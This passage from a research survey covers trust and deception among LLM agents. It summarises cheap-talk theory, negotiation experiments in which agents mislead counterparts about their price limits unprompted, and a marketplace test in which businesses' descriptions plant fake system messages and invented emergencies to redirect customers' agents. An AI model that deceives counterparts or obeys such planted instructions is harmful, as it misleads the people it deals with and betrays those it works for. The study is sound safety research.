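Two broad messages can be credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". When the shop hears the first, it orders for the middle of that range, 0.15. When it hears the second, it orders for 0.65. If the true share is exactly 0.3, the supplier would like an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the true share is lower, the supplier prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the supplier prefers 0.65, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message.

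To find the boundary $x$ for any gap $b$ between the two sides' interests, set the supplier's preferred order at the boundary, $x+b$, halfway between the two possible orders:

$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{x+1}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$, this gives 0.3. The same reasoning makes each range $4b$ longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available, so at most two messages can be credible. Once the gap reaches 0.25, even two ranges no longer fit. The listener should then ignore the sender, whose messages economists call "babbling".

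A shop that believes exact figures will order too much nearly every time, and its average loss depends on the gap.

| What the shop does | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the supplier's exact figure | 0.009 | 0.167 |
| Relies only on "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | No credible message exists |
| Ignores the supplier and orders for 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a small gap, the gullible shop does better than the sceptical one, because a figure that is always slightly too high still contains a lot of information. With a gap of 0.5, the gullible shop loses twice as much as it would by ignoring the supplier. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge, and an agent that meets a stranger in a market may know little about that.

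According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and human receivers often trust messages too much even when they know what the sender has to gain. Simulated agents that learn by trial and error came closer to the theory in one respect in a 2024 experiment by Condorelli and Furlan, cited in *Truthful AI Advisors*. Their messages tended to become less informative as their interests diverged. But language models learn language mostly from human text, so they may also have picked up human habits of trust.

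### Misleading claims that agents came up with themselves

When a buyer and a seller bargain only over price, they have little reason to believe each other's claims, because every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. The seller wants the buyer to think the seller's costs are high, whether or not they are. Both sides do share an interest in reaching some deal.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest. In each of up to six rounds, both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If it never did, both earned nothing.

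Five models each played both roles, with 80 trials in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit was given a range for it, such as $1.20 to $2.10 for the rice seller.

The agents misled others even though their prompts didn't ask them to. The prompts described each agent's role, limit and personality, and the rules of the game. In one trial, a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented $1.95 as a "fair price" although it would have accepted $1.29.

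A judge model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored how honest the informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. An average near 1 could also come from a mixture of outright lies and withheld information, which scored 2. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different scores, so the comparisons between experiments are more reliable than the scores themselves.

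The judge also scored how readily the uninformed agent accepted claims it couldn't verify. The average scores were between 2.3 and 2.7, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither agent knew the other's limit, the averages were between 1.4 and 2.1.

The uninformed agents ended up with most of the gain from trade, which suggests that the misleading claims did not work well, since effective ones should have given most of it to the informed agents.

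| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain (%) | Uninformed seller's share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 58 | 64 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace this to the offers. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price that the other side could not accept. A buyer that knows only the range might bid $1.30 for rice that the seller can't sell for under $1.80, a bid it would see no point in making if it knew the seller's limit. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, which moved the final price against them.

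The uninformed agents sounded fairly trusting in their messages but bargained hard in their bids. This resembles the gap that Huang and colleagues found between what agents write in a discussion and what they answer in private, so a trusting tone is weak evidence that an agent has believed a false claim. The experiment also tested only claims about the speaker's own price limit. A buyer can protect itself against a false price limit by bidding low, but bidding low helps much less against a false claim that a broken phone works.

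Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for its own profit, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. The reward did not measure honesty. The prosecutor model that Wei and colleagues trained for persuasion had changed in a similar way. When buyer and seller trained together, they settled into aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and reduced the total gain. Every completed trade in this game yields the full gain, so the loss must have come from deals that fell through.

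### False claims that experimenters supplied

Other experiments plant the false claims themselves, which makes it easier to compare different kinds. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did this in a simulated market that Microsoft built for the purpose. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customer's gain is

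$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $V$ is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price of the items. $F$ is 1 if the business provides every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. A customer who wants an $11 dish and live music gains about $11 from a restaurant that has both, and loses $11 at one that has no music.

The experimenters wrote manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions. The table paraphrases their restaurant examples.

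| Tactic | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Authority | A listing in the Michelin Guide and an award nomination, both invented |
| Social proof | More than 50,000 satisfied customers and an invented review |
| Fear | A warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Basic instruction | A fake system message ordering agents to always pick this restaurant |
| Instruction with an emergency | A fake alert that a named rival had closed over *E. coli* and that others were under FBI investigation, with an order not to contact them |

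The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the first three, and the manipulating business usually received fewer than one of three possible payments. The fake emergency had some effect on Gemini, whose agents made an average of 1.6 payments to the manipulating restaurant.

GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 4B, did much worse. The fake instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulator. Ordinary marketing falsehoods also brought it more payments, and the two open models were particularly susceptible to invented credentials and popularity.

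The stronger models may have done better without recognising the claims as false. No customer had asked for a restaurant with a Michelin listing, so an agent that looked only for the requested items at the lowest price would have ignored a real listing too. None of the tactics misstated a menu, a price or an amenity, the facts that determine the customer's gain. A false claim about an amenity, such as live music, would have been a harder test.

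The fake emergency combines a false claim (the rival has closed) with an order (don't contact it), so it is also unclear whether agents avoided the rival because they believed the claim or because they obeyed the order. The basic instruction contains almost no factual claim but still worked on the weaker models, which suggests that obedience was often enough.

Customers' agents also rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 compared the most, but it still chose the first offer in 60% of contractor trials and the third in 13%. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a problem for competition, since a business gains more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal. It probably also helps false claims succeed, because an agent that pays the first business to reply never hears from competitors who might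 contradict that business's claims.

### Verified facts and costly lies

A market operator can prevent some false claims by giving agents the facts directly. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten recent models. In their bargaining game, a seller with a private cost $c$ and a buyer with a private value $v$ take turns proposing a price. The operator either tells them nothing about each other, tells them only whether some price would benefit both, or reveals both $c$ and $v$. The second option is a coarse message, like those in the supplier example, but the agents can rely on it because it comes from the operator rather than the other agent. Under the third, it is pointless for the seller to lie about its cost because the buyer already knows it.

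They scored each outcome on whether the agents agreed and how evenly they split the gain:

$$W(p) = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, a price of 60 scores 1, a price of 50 scores 0.75, a price of 42 scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0.

Replacing the coarse message with exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 in negotiations of up to six messages. But Grok 4.7's score dropped from 0.71 to 0.17, and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the maximum gains when they knew only how the traders ranked, but 64% when everyone knew the exact figures. With the exact figures, they raised their price demands until profitable trades failed. An agent that knows the other side's limit also knows how much it can demand, so for some models, sharing exact figures probably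 did more harm than the lies it prevented would have done.

Operators can instead penalise lying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where buyers rate their purchases, and a second version where some sales also carry a warrant that the buyer can challenge. If a successful challenge costs the seller money, the warranted claim is no longer cheap talk. Reputation can also discourage lying without a formal penalty. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a record of reliable behaviour and repeated dealings can both make a speaker credible, though neither helps much in a one-off sale between strangers.

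Penalties also require someone to establish what was true. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, records each item's actual condition along with the agents' messages, which few real markets do. Researchers can therefore check what a seller's agent wrote about a phone against the phone's recorded condition.

### Help offered on conditions

Agents can also bargain over information. One agent might offer to fix another's code if it first receives a password. If the second agent accepts, it gives away a secret without necessarily believing anything false. But if the promise of help is false, the second agent has also believed a false claim, and it can't take the password back.

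Haggling over such an offer can take several messages, which may add to the risk. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found that privacy violations increased when agents talked over several turns instead of one.

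## What the evidence shows about trust between agents

Trust here means the weight an agent gives another agent's claim without checking it. If one agent reports that Kenny Lofton played football, a second agent trusts the first to the extent that the report alone changes the second's answer. Agents that work for the same person have less reason to doubt one another than a buyer's agent and a seller's agent do, and checking every message would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work.

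### Trust, obedience and agreement

An agent can give the same answer for other reasons. It may say "football" because its prompt tells it to adopt the group's view, or because it already took Lofton for a footballer before its peer answered. If it has never heard of Lofton and can't look him up, it may repeat the only answer it has seen without much confidence in it.

Experiments on trust between agents don't always distinguish a peer's reliability from its agreement with the model being tested. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) put models into a simulated quiz with peers whose "trust level" ranged from 0% to 100%. The level was the share of earlier rounds in which the peer had given the same answer as the model. A peer that had matched every answer, including the model's mistakes, would score 100%, so the level measures agreement and is weak evidence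 of reliability.

Calibrated trust means giving another agent's word as much weight as its reliability and independence warrant. Reliability depends on the task. *Σ-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a peer that reasons well about mathematics but fails at questions that require looking things up. A peer is independent if its errors have different causes from those of others who make the same claim. *Σ-Mem* proposes that agents keep a running record of which peers were right on which tasks and which peers tend to fail together.

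### A calculation with two peers

Suppose that an agent is 90% sure that Lofton played baseball. A peer that is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer, denies it. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by how likely the denial is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{baseball} \mid \text{denial})}{P(\text{not baseball} \mid \text{denial})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25$$

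Odds of 2.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 69%. The agent should still answer "baseball", but with less confidence. If a second, independent peer with the same record also denies it, the odds fall to 0.56 to 1 and the probability to 36%, and the agent should change its answer. Giving up a true answer after two such denials is therefore not a mistake in reasoning.

If the second peer only repeats the first, it would have made the same denial whether or not Lofton played baseball. Its denial therefore adds no information, and the agent's confidence should stay at 69%.

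Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the second peer repeats the first peer's answer half the time and otherwise judges for itself. The probability that both peers deny the claim is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it is true and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it is false. The two denials divide the odds that the claim is true by six, which leaves the agent 60% sure, so it should keep its answer.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a general formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of $k$ sources have correlation $\rho$, the sources are together worth

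$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

### Copies of a model and copies of an article

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as the votes in Becker and colleagues' experiments suggested. Mixing different models only partly solves this, because their errors are correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. The correlation was stronger among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Replacing a weak peer with a more accurate one may therefore improve reliability but make the agents' errors less independent.

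Models also accept a wrong answer most easily when it is one they tend to give themselves. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, identified each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then suggested that answer to the model. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. All nine models tested this way accepted their own typical mistakes more often than comparable ones. This is reasonable up to a point, since an answer that already seemed likely should need less support. But a suggestion from a source with the same weaknesses is weaker evidence, so a calibrated agent would give it less weight.

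Agents that read the same article have a similar problem. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave single models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Each claim came with one or more short news reports from invented outlets, and the model had to judge the claim true or false. The table shows the percentage of claims that the models accepted as true.

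| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same, with a note that all are reprints of one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

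The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so reprints could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to the note. Three reprints of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so a calibrated reader would have accepted about as many claims with the note as after a single report. Pro accepted 64% after a single report and none with the note, perhaps because it took the note as a hint that the story was dubious. Its answers made more sense when it could also choose "unsure", which it did for every claim with the note and for 89% of the claims with a single report.

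An agent that searches the web will often find reprinted news articles. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that at least 19% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Their copy-detection software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

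Separate agents can also draw the same wrong conclusion from true material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had five agents read the same feed of true but suggestively arranged posts. By majority vote, the agents still accepted unsupported rumours more than half the time.

### Changing only the source

The most direct way to study trust is to keep a message the same and change who it appears to come from.

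Kawada and Kellis did this with wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which arrived either as the output of a tool or as a sentence from the user. They also measured how much of the model's initial view survives such a message:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = w \cdot \log(\text{odds before}) + \phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the push from the message, and $w$ is the weight the model keeps on its own view. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. Measured weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a single denial would lower the confidence of the agent that was 90% sure about baseball to 38% instead of 69%, even if it judged the peer's reliability correctly.

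All nine models gave their own view less weight when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85), and they adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a tool. Adoption also rose by a median of 18 percentage points when the user wrote "my calculator showed" a number instead of "I believe the answer is" that number, although a user can write this without having used a calculator.

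Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed the same yes-or-no answer to friends, human experts or other language models. The answer was right half the time, at random. When nine supposed experts all gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the four models tested followed them in 36.5% of cases, compared with 16.0% for nine other language models. The rate for friends was about the same as for language models. On moral questions, the rates were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models.

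The 16% is only slightly higher than the 10% to 12% of reading questions that the same models got wrong without seeing anyone else's answer, so nine unanimous language models misled them on only a few more. Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the answer probabilities of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Nine wrong answers shifted its log-odds by 8.0 when they came from experts and by 3.7 when they came from language models. One answer from an independent peer that is right 80% of the time justifies a shift of 1.4, so the nine language models counted for fewer than three such peers and the nine experts for almost six.

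*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested how often twelve open-weight models abandoned their own answer when seven peers all gave the same wrong one, varying only how the peers were labeled. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label. When the peers were labeled, the rate depended on whether they belonged to the model's own group.

| Labels | Peers in the model's own group (%) | Peers in the other group (%) |
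|---|---|---|
| "Group Blue" or "Group Green", assigned arbitrarily | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistant or human participant | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The colours are the clearest case of miscalibration, because they changed the rate fourfold despite carrying no information about who is right. Models also preferred peers from their own family, although those peers are the least independent and the most likely to share their errors. A single peer with the correct answer did not help much. When that peer came from the other group and the wrong majority came from the model's own, the models followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of cases.

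When agents reasoned step by step before answering, the rate for unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%, and most of the effects of the labels disappeared. Agents that answer immediately may therefore be far more sensitive to names and roles than agents that reason first. The direction of the effect can also differ between models, as it did when Huang and colleagues added a supervisor note to persuasive messages.

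A peer's past performance should be a better guide than a label, but models can ignore it when they see the peer's reasoning. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They trained two small models on this task, then swapped the peers' behaviour in the final round, so that a model relying on the record would follow the wrong peer. When the peers showed their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by at most about five points, so the small models were evidently judging the arguments and ignoring the record. This helped them when the peers swapped, but when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

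Zhou and colleagues define the record as the earlier questions and the peers' answers, without the correct answers. A weak model may not be able to tell from this record who was reliable, but stronger models picked out the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash had to assess the peers before it saw the new question, swapping the peers' behaviour cut its accuracy by more than 40%. It was clearly relying on the record, which is usually sensible but reduces accuracy when a good source makes an error.

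### Do agents trust one another too much?

The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents adopt claims from their peers.
2. They would reject many of these claims if they considered them alone.
3. They do not weigh how reliable or independent the source is.
4. They therefore give their peers' word more weight than it deserves.

The best objection to the first premise is that agents may adopt each other's answers because they think they have been told to. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three agents debate for two rounds. The prompt asked each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which an agent could easily read as a request to move towards the others' answers. In a second version, Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. The agents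 gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Eagerness to please therefore doesn't seem to explain the changes, although the new prompt still asked the agents to analyse their peers' solutions.

Kawada and Kellis provide the strongest support for the second premise. They found that models adopt wrong solutions even when they are able to reject them. They gave models logic problems in which a solution must meet every condition on a list. When asked only to check a proposed solution, the models often correctly rejected it. When the same solution was suggested while they were solving the problem, they adopted it in 93% to 100% of the cases where they had rejected it before.

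However, many of the claims in other experiments are ones the agent would not have rejected alone. The models in the 2024 group chat knew at most about half of the answers beforehand, and nobody could know anything about the invented people in the news reports. If several sources agree, none disagrees and checking is impossible, it is often reasonable to believe them. People learn most of what they know about history this way. An agent that refused to believe such sources would also miss truths. The models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rate as false ones.

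An agent that gives up a correct answer may have been justified in doing so if it was unsure. If it is 60% confident and a peer that is right 80% of the time says the answer is wrong, its confidence should fall to 27%. Counting the correct answers that agents give up is therefore not enough to show that they trust each other too much. But calibrated trust should not make answers worse on average, and experiments can test this.

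Wynn and colleagues compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after they debated, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions. Accuracy was lower after the debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest drop was 12 points, from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on general knowledge, and the largest gain was 5.6 points. Individual agents also changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Song and colleagues likewise found that models typically lost more right answers than they gained from their peers.

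This is good evidence of misplaced trust in those models, but they are small and old, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Discussion can also help: in the debates by Becker and colleagues, correct information sometimes spread better than false information.

The right amount of trust also depends on the agent that receives the message. Where the models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic test could almost never find the answer alone, a wrong suggestion close to the truth *raised* their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. Where they would have succeeded 76% of the time, the same kind of suggestion cut their success rate to 22%. Suppose that a correct suggestion would raise it to 95%. Consulting a source that is right with probability $r$ then helps only if

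$$0.95\,r + 0.22\,(1-r) > 0.76$$

which requires $r$ to be above 0.74. A peer that is right 70% of the time would help a weak agent and harm this one. A rule such as "always consult the reviewer" can't be right for every agent in a mixed group.

The third premise is too strong. Agents do respond to the source of a claim, and most of the labels that sway them, such as "expert" or "calculator", usually indicate a reliable source. The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment could not know that the experts were right only half the time.

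Some recent models can also handle dependence between sources very well. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt included how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. In one version, the researchers also instructed the model to count each source only once. This rule is right if a source's three reports are exact copies, but it throws away evidence if they are independent.

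With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. The rule produces almost that much error by itself, which implies that their answers without the instruction were nearly perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less accurate. When the reports were exact copies, the instruction lowered its squared error by 0.03, so its probabilities without the instruction must typically have been off by at least 17 percentage points.

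In this test, the models were given the reliability of every report and how the reports were related, which an agent in an ordinary group chat doesn't know. The best current models may therefore be able to weigh their peers properly but lack the information to do it. Arbitrary colours affected the open-weight models, which suggests that weaker models also use meaningless cues to make up for the missing information.

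The claim that agents distribute trust badly is easier to defend than the claim that they trust each other too much overall. An agent that is 99.9% confident in an answer would be justified in abandoning it if seven independent peers, each right 80% of the time, all agreed on a different one. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models kept their answer against seven unanimous peers most of the time. This was too stubborn if the peers were independent and fairly reliable, but sensible if they were copies of one unreliable model. The models had no way to know which was true, so the experiment can't show whether they trusted their peers too much or too little.

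### Cases from deployed systems

Public accounts of one deployed agent passing an invented fact to another are hard to find. Hu and colleagues cite a related case from a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reported. A Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorised exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. The agent treated its guess as fact, but this happened in a test, and the error did not come from another agent.

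*LLMs Trust Their Own* cites an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and faced strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms. This is evidence of social influence outside a designed experiment, but it concerns the agents' behavior, not whether they believed a false claim.

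The lack of reported cases doesn't mean that the problem is rare, because once an agent has restated a false claim in its own words, the message looks like any other. To trace the claim, an operator would need logs that record where each claim first appeared and which agents had read it before repeating it. Researchers can usually trace a claim because they planted it.

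## Rejecting false claims while accepting corrections

An agent that never changed its answers would be safe from other agents' false claims, but it would also keep every mistake it started with. Tan and colleagues use "gullibility" for giving up right answers when somebody argues against them, and "stubbornness" for keeping wrong answers when somebody corrects them.

Curing one fault can easily worsen the other, so a fair test has to measure both. Let $a$ be the share of questions an agent answers correctly at first, $w$ the share of those right answers that it loses, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that it corrects:

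$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-w) + (1-a)\,c$$

An agent that starts at 70% accuracy stays there if it is completely stubborn. If it is gullible, with $w = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, it drops to 52%, even though it accepts most corrections. If it is balanced, with $w = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, it rises to 78%.

Listening to others improves an agent's accuracy only if $(1-a)c > aw$, where $a$ is its initial accuracy, $c$ is the fraction of its wrong answers that it corrects, and $w$ is the fraction of its right answers that it abandons. For an agent that starts at 70% accuracy, $c$ must be more than about 2.3 times $w$. For one that starts at 90%, it must be more than nine times $w$, so more accurate agents should also be harder to persuade.

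### Training an agent to do both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training, which generates its own examples from arguments between two small models.

1. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each answer a trivia question without seeing the other's answer, which makes disagreement more likely.
2. They argue for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies. As persuader, it appeals to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and as listener, it tries to be either accepting or resistant. The replies form a tree of possible conversations, and a branch ends when the models agree.
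3. Each reply $y$ gets a point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies $C(y)$ that directly follow it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in C(y)} s(y')$$

4. Two alternative replies to the same message form a training pair if they give different answers, and the higher-scoring one is preferred. Resistance is more common in these pairs than acceptance, so the researchers discard some of those examples to balance the two.
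5. The model learns to imitate the preferred replies. Direct preference optimisation, the method that taught the altered agent of 2024 to argue at length, then makes them more likely relative to the rejected ones.

The score rewards a reply such as "I disagree" if it leads to right answers later. As defined, it can also rank a wrong reply that prolongs an argument above a right reply that ends it, because later replies can add points. The results suggest that this did little harm.

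The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results, in per cent, on new trivia dialogues. In half of the dialogues the model had to keep a right answer, and in the other half it had to accept a correction.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

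At these rates, an agent that started at 70% would fall to 57% without training and rise to 77% with balanced training.

When another model argued for falsehoods, the untrained model adopted them 61% of the time, the balanced one 23% and the resistance-only one 15%. A test of resistance alone would therefore have ranked the resistance-only model above the balanced one. But some of the resistance-only models had learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

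Balanced training also made a team less sensitive to speaking order. On commonsense questions, which the training didn't include, an untrained 70B model and an 8B model averaged 78.5% accuracy after discussion when the small model went first and 73.2% when the large one did. Both models initially answered independently, so the one that went first was the first to respond to the other's answer. With balanced training for the large model, the two orders gave 77.7% and 78.5%. The training removed the drop in accuracy from having the large model go first, but it didn't improve on the untrained pair's best result.

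Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determines whether a trained 8B model switches to another agent's answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. The other agent's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the two answers and pick the one it rated more plausible.

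That works when the model partly knows the truth. It offers little protection against claims about an invented product, which the model knows nothing about, or against mistakes the model tends to make itself. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt mistakes of this second kind most readily.

### When balance pays

Tan and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 under the name Holistic DPO. They sent Llama 3.1 8B three misleading or three corrective messages in a row and recorded its replies. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a better reply to each message, refuting the misleading ones and accepting the corrections. Each turn yielded two training pairs. In one, the better reply was marked as preferred over the original, and in the other, the right answer to the question afterwards was marked as preferred. A resistance-only version left out the corrective messages.

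The last column of the table applies the formula to their results. All figures are percentages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Knowledge | 37.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 63.1 |
| With a cautious prompt | Knowledge | 37.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 63.7 |
| Resistance only | Knowledge | 36.5 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 43.2 |
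| Holistic DPO | Knowledge | 37.5 | 73.5 | 89.4 | 65.8 |
| Untrained | Safety | 72.0 | 94.2 | 71.7 | 24.2 |
| With a cautious prompt | Safety | 72.0 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 38.1 |
| Resistance only | Safety | 90.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 89.6 |
| Holistic DPO | Safety | 89.0 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |

Tan and colleagues recommend the balanced model for safety-critical uses. By this calculation, though, the resistance-only model does better on safety questions. It starts with 90% of them right, so it has far more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. The balanced model does better on knowledge questions, but it still loses nearly three quarters of its right answers.

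The untrained model's 63% on knowledge questions is also weak evidence that it can tell corrections from falsehoods. The experiment follows every wrong answer with a correction and every right answer with a falsehood, so a model that always switched its answer would get the same score.

Real groups differ from the first example. Suppose an agent receives false messages about only a tenth of the questions it answered correctly, and corrections on half of those it got wrong. The gullible agent from that example would then end with 78% of its answers right, and the balanced one with 77%. So how suspicious an agent should be depends on how often others mislead it, which its developer may not know.

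Strong models can also resist correction. GPT-4o accepted 85% of corrections on knowledge questions and only 26% on safety questions, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99% on knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that capable models rely too much on their existing knowledge. Alternatively, a larger share of the questions GPT-4o gets wrong may have doubtful official answers, in which case some of its rejections were reasonable.

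### Training against persuasion alone

Huang and colleagues, who had varied the persuader's authority and the listener's self-esteem, also trained models to resist persuasion. For each of six models, they collected 500 cases in which persuasion had made the model give up a right answer. They trained the model on 400 of these to recognise the persuader's tactics and keep its answer, then tested it on the other 100. They also tried a prompt telling the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model kept a right answer.

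| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

The prompt worked better than training for three of the six models, and it needs no access to the weights. Training had almost no effect on the Llama models. GPT-4o-mini's success may be partly due to a different training method, since it was trained through OpenAI's own service, while the researchers trained the others.

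Huang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still accepted valid corrections. A model that never changed any answer would score 100% on this measure, so the 98.6% could reflect good judgment or just a tendency to reject all challenges, valid or not. They did test the models' knowledge before any persuasion, and the trained models still answered 92% to 99% of the questions correctly.

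Xu and colleagues, who built MANBENCH, trained a small Llama model on reasoning that had successfully resisted a misleading group. After this training, the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure from a misleading group with roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when they tested it with a whole group arguing for the correct answer, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone. A stubborn model would have kept those answers, so this one had apparently learned to oppose the group.

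Adding examples of useful guidance fixed this. The model then lost 21.5% of its right answers when the group was misleading and 1.1% when the group was correct. Neither figure measures how many *wrong* answers the model changed to right ones when the group was correct, so $c$ in the formula remains unknown.

### Instructions in the prompt

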